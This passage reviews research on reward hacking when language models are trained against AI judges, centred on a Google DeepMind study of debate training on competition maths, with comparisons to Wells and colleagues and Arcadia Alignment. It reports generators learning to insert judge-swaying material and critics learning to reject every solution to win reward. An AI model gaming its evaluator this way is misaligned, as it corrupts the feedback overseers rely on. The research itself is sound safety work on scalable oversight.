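None of the 12 combinations of model and judge improved accuracy by more than four points on average. When Wang rewarded correct answers directly, the larger model gained 5.4 points. The smaller model made no detectable gain, so its failure to improve when trained against a judge may be due to the short training. But its accuracy stayed at about 32% with direct rewards, so training against the judge caused the collapse to 2% or 9%.

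All four judges in the table were larger than the model they judged, so judge hacking doesn't require a judge weaker than the model. Across the 12 combinations, the model tended to fool the judge less when the judge had been better at separating right from wrong solutions before training (a rank correlation of −0.69). Wang couldn't tell whether the judge's skill or its lead over the model matters more.

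The 7B judge accepted one solution whose only error was in the last step, where it gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31. A critic could have pointed out the error in one sentence.

### Adding a critic that trains too

A Google DeepMind team tested whether such a critic helps in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model supplies the reward that people supply in RLHF. The team used a private collection of problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school pupils. They trained on half of the problems and measured accuracy on the other half.

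The model in training is in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the frozen judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. At first the model solves slightly fewer problems than the judge, but it soon overtakes it. The team compared three ways of training:

1. In the single-player baseline, the model writes a solution and the judge decides whether the final answer is correct.
2. In the debate, a second copy of the model reads the solution and criticises it before the judge decides.
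3. In the third condition, a program compares the final answer with the correct one. This replaces the judge and serves as the ceiling.

The judge votes eight times on each solution. If six votes accept it, the generator (the copy of the model that wrote the solution) receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. The critic receives a higher reward when the judge rejects the solution, whether or not the solution is right. The generator has an open role, since it chooses its own answer. Both copies share one set of weights, so each training step teaches the same model to solve and to criticise. Both reason privately before they write, and the critic can write at most 50, 100 or 150 words.

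The team mainly wants to know how often the generator is right. In a post about the study, the team explains that a developer would keep only the generator's first answer after training. The critic and the judge therefore matter only for their effect on the generator's training.

The team also tracks the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

(TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

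TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and FN and TN are the numbers of right and wrong answers that it rejects. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one that guesses. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right, and a judge accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. It accepts 75 answers, and its coefficient is 0.60. If the generator learns to get 98% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones accepted, the judge accepts 96 answers, but its coefficient falls to 0.18. So a rising reward with a falling coefficient is a sign of judge hacking.

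### What the critic changed

The single-player baseline showed that pattern. Its reward kept rising, while the judge's coefficient fell and the generator's accuracy peaked and then declined. The generator learned to add material meant to influence the judge rather than solve the problem. One such habit appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

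With a critic, the judge's coefficient held up for much longer. The generator's accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed near its peak.

| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
| --- | --- |
| Single-player baseline | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| Reward from the correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate thus gained 2.1 of the 4.7 points between the baseline and the ceiling, a performance gap recovered of 45%. The baseline and the ceiling are both trained models. The percentage is uncertain because the gap is small. The ceiling comes from a single training run, and its 95% interval extends down to 75.9%. If the ceiling were 75.9%, debate would have recovered about 66% of the gap. If the interval extends equally far upwards, a ceiling at its upper end would reduce the figure to about 34%.

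The team estimates a 99.9% probability that debate's peak is really higher than the baseline's, but calls this estimate overconfident because it treats several solutions to one problem as independent. The comparison also pools three baseline runs and four debate runs with different word limits or prompts.

The two-point difference probably understates debate's practical advantage. The team found each run's peak by checking answers against the key. A developer without a key would not know when to stop training, and stopping late hurts the baseline much more than it hurts debate. However, debate takes more training steps to reach its peak, partly because only half of each batch trains the generator.

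A procedure that works with prompted models may fail in training. Double consultancy, in which the judge compares two independent cases, did well with prompted judges in the experiments of Arnesen and colleagues and of Jiang and colleagues. The Google DeepMind team used a similar procedure in training, showing the judge two of the generator's solutions and rewarding the one the judge preferred. The generator learned to hack the judge faster than in the baseline, because the judge's preference often depended on something other than correctness. The procedures differ, since both of the generator's solutions may be wrong, but comparison alone was evidently not enough to prevent hacking.

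### Instructions that training overrides

Rewards influenced the trained models more than prompts did. One version of the critic's prompt told it to confirm correct solutions and object only to real errors. This critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, when it behaved like a critic prompted to make the strongest case against every solution.

This matters for the proposer-critic debates in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, where the critic's prompt includes a promise of reward for agreeing with a correct solution. If the critic were actually rewarded for getting solutions rejected, it would probably soon stop agreeing, and the judges would lose the second opinion that helped them.

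The Google DeepMind team also instructed the generator to give wrong answers. Accuracy started much lower, but training raised it to a similar peak, apparently because solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending an error. The team calls this a relatively mild test. A model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might not stop as readily as one that was only following a prompt.

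### A weaker judge and a second turn

In the prompted experiments of Kenton and colleagues, extra rounds made no significant difference. In training with the standard judge, letting the generator answer the critic also brought no advantage. But it did help when the Google DeepMind team weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words.

With the weakened judge, the baseline became unreliable fastest, debate without a rebuttal held up better, and debate with a rebuttal held up best. The generator's accuracy was also lowest with the baseline and highest with the rebuttal, where it almost matched the accuracy reached with the standard judge and no rebuttal. The weakened judge started less accurate but deteriorated at about the same rate as the standard one, so the team suspects that the rate of decline matters more than the starting accuracy.

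It is less clear that better arguments were responsible. The critic facing the weakened judge often pointed to errors that did not exist, and the generator replied with more forceful language. Yet the judge checked the mathematics more closely when there was a rebuttal. Perhaps a reply to a false objection helps the judge mainly by making it look at the solution again.

### The critic can exploit the judge too

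The team got these results only after restricting the critic. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote increasingly long objections and won on almost every problem, and the team reports in its post that the generator's accuracy collapsed. The team thinks debate training probably leads to hacking the judge unless something restrains the players. A limit of up to 150 words prevented the collapse, although the critic still dominated occasionally at 150 words. The limit also keeps the critic from explaining a subtle error at length.

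The problem was clearer in concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), which *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* discusses as the closest comparison. Wells and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters on the harder questions in MATH, a set of competition problems. The judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B or, in other runs, the untrained Qwen3 model. They compared training with a single player, training with a debate in which a critic attacks the proposed solution, and training on the correct answers. One version of the debate ended with the critique, and another added a rebuttal and a final reply from the critic.

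The generator's accuracy rose in every run. With the Llama judge, accuracy under both versions of debate ended between that of the single player and that of training on correct answers. With the Qwen3 judge, the methods were hard to tell apart. Wells and colleagues show the gains only in charts, from a single random seed, and acknowledge that they refined the debate prompts more than the single-player prompts. The result is encouraging for debate but does not establish the size of its advantage.

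In the longer debates, the Llama judge's verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mostly because it rejected correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution harshly. The Qwen3 judge deteriorated in the same way, but more slowly.

The generator can keep improving under such a judge as long as right answers earn more reward on average than wrong ones. Suppose 80% of its answers are right, and the judge accepts 20% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones. The judge's verdicts are correct only 35% of the time, worse than tossing a coin, but a right answer is still four times as likely to be rewarded as a wrong one. The accuracy of a judge's verdicts, which most prompted studies report, can therefore be a poor guide to what a model will learn. If the critic became so persuasive that the judge rejected everything, right and wrong answers would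 earn the same reward, and training would no longer push the generator towards right answers.

The Google DeepMind team attributes the contrast with its own results partly to the task. The Qwen3 model could already solve most of the problems, and the team thinks this led Wells and colleagues to weaken it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. The order of turns may also matter. The critic spoke last in both of Wells and colleagues' debate formats, whereas the generator got the extra turn in the Google DeepMind experiment. No experiment has changed only the last speaker, so this explanation is a guess.

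### Whether the critic needs training

If critics tend to hack the judge, the simplest remedy would be to train only the generator. The research group Arcadia Alignment studied this without training any weights. It had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each of 28 problems (programming tasks, formal proofs and grid puzzles) and 50 critiques of each solution. It then simulated training by selecting the solutions that a weaker judge scored highest and the critiques that lowered those scores most.

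On the programming tasks, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made them more convincing but less often correct. Adding an ordinary critique reversed the loss of accuracy. Selecting the most damaging of ten critiques did not detectably improve accuracy further, which suggests that a prompted critic may be enough.

In preliminary training runs by the Google DeepMind team, by contrast, a generator trained with a frozen critic did no better than the single-player baseline, or worse. The team concluded that the critic has to train alongside the generator. The two results may be compatible. Selection only chooses among solutions the model already writes, so it can't show a generator gradually learning what a fixed critic overlooks. A few dozen questions are also too few to rule out a modest benefit from a stronger critic.

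In a separate experiment, the Google DeepMind team trained the critic by rewarding it for being right. The critic learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on the judge reaching the correct verdict. The team suspects that the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent or too hard to change.

### Consultancy and the missing baseline

The single-player baseline is close to open consultancy, since one model chooses an answer and argues for it. Wells and colleagues call theirs consultancy. But the judge asks no questions and the model makes no further speeches, so the judge reads less one-sided argument than in a full consultancy. Elasky and colleagues call this arrangement "opening-only consultancy" and consider it the closest equivalent of an ordinary model-based reward.

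*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that its judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, solves 66.7% of the problems in the validation half when answering alone. Even the single-player baseline surpassed the judge by about six points at its peak, and debate did so by eight. Wells and colleagues don't report how accurately Llama 3.1 8B answers alone.

Neither study trains a model on the judge's unaided answers, which would be the counterpart of direct answering. The judge would solve each problem several times without seeing the generator's solution, so the generator's arguments could not sway it, and the generator would be rewarded for matching the judge's answers. The right answer would earn the most reward wherever the judge gave it more often than any particular wrong one. On problems that the judge consistently got wrong, however, the generator would learn the judge's mistakes.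 Without this baseline, it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from debate and how much from the judge's mathematical ability.

### Questions that nobody can work out

Both studies use problems whose answers can be worked out from the question, so the judge can check a disputed step. The judge often cannot check a disputed claim on questions of fact, and training the critic would not change that.

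The generator also has less to learn from such questions. Practice at algebra can help it solve a new algebra problem, but being rewarded for naming one enzyme correctly doesn't help it name another. Training might make the generator's recall more reliable, but it cannot supply facts that neither the generator nor the judge has.

Persuasive habits can work on any question. When the Google DeepMind team trained a model on a fifth of the problems, its ability to convince the judge carried over to new problems better than its ability to solve them. The team suggests that a judge makes similar errors on all kinds of questions, while mathematical skills are more specific. Factual knowledge is more specific still, so training on MMLU-style questions may favor persuasion over correctness even more strongly. That would make a critic more necessary, though its claims would also be harder to check.
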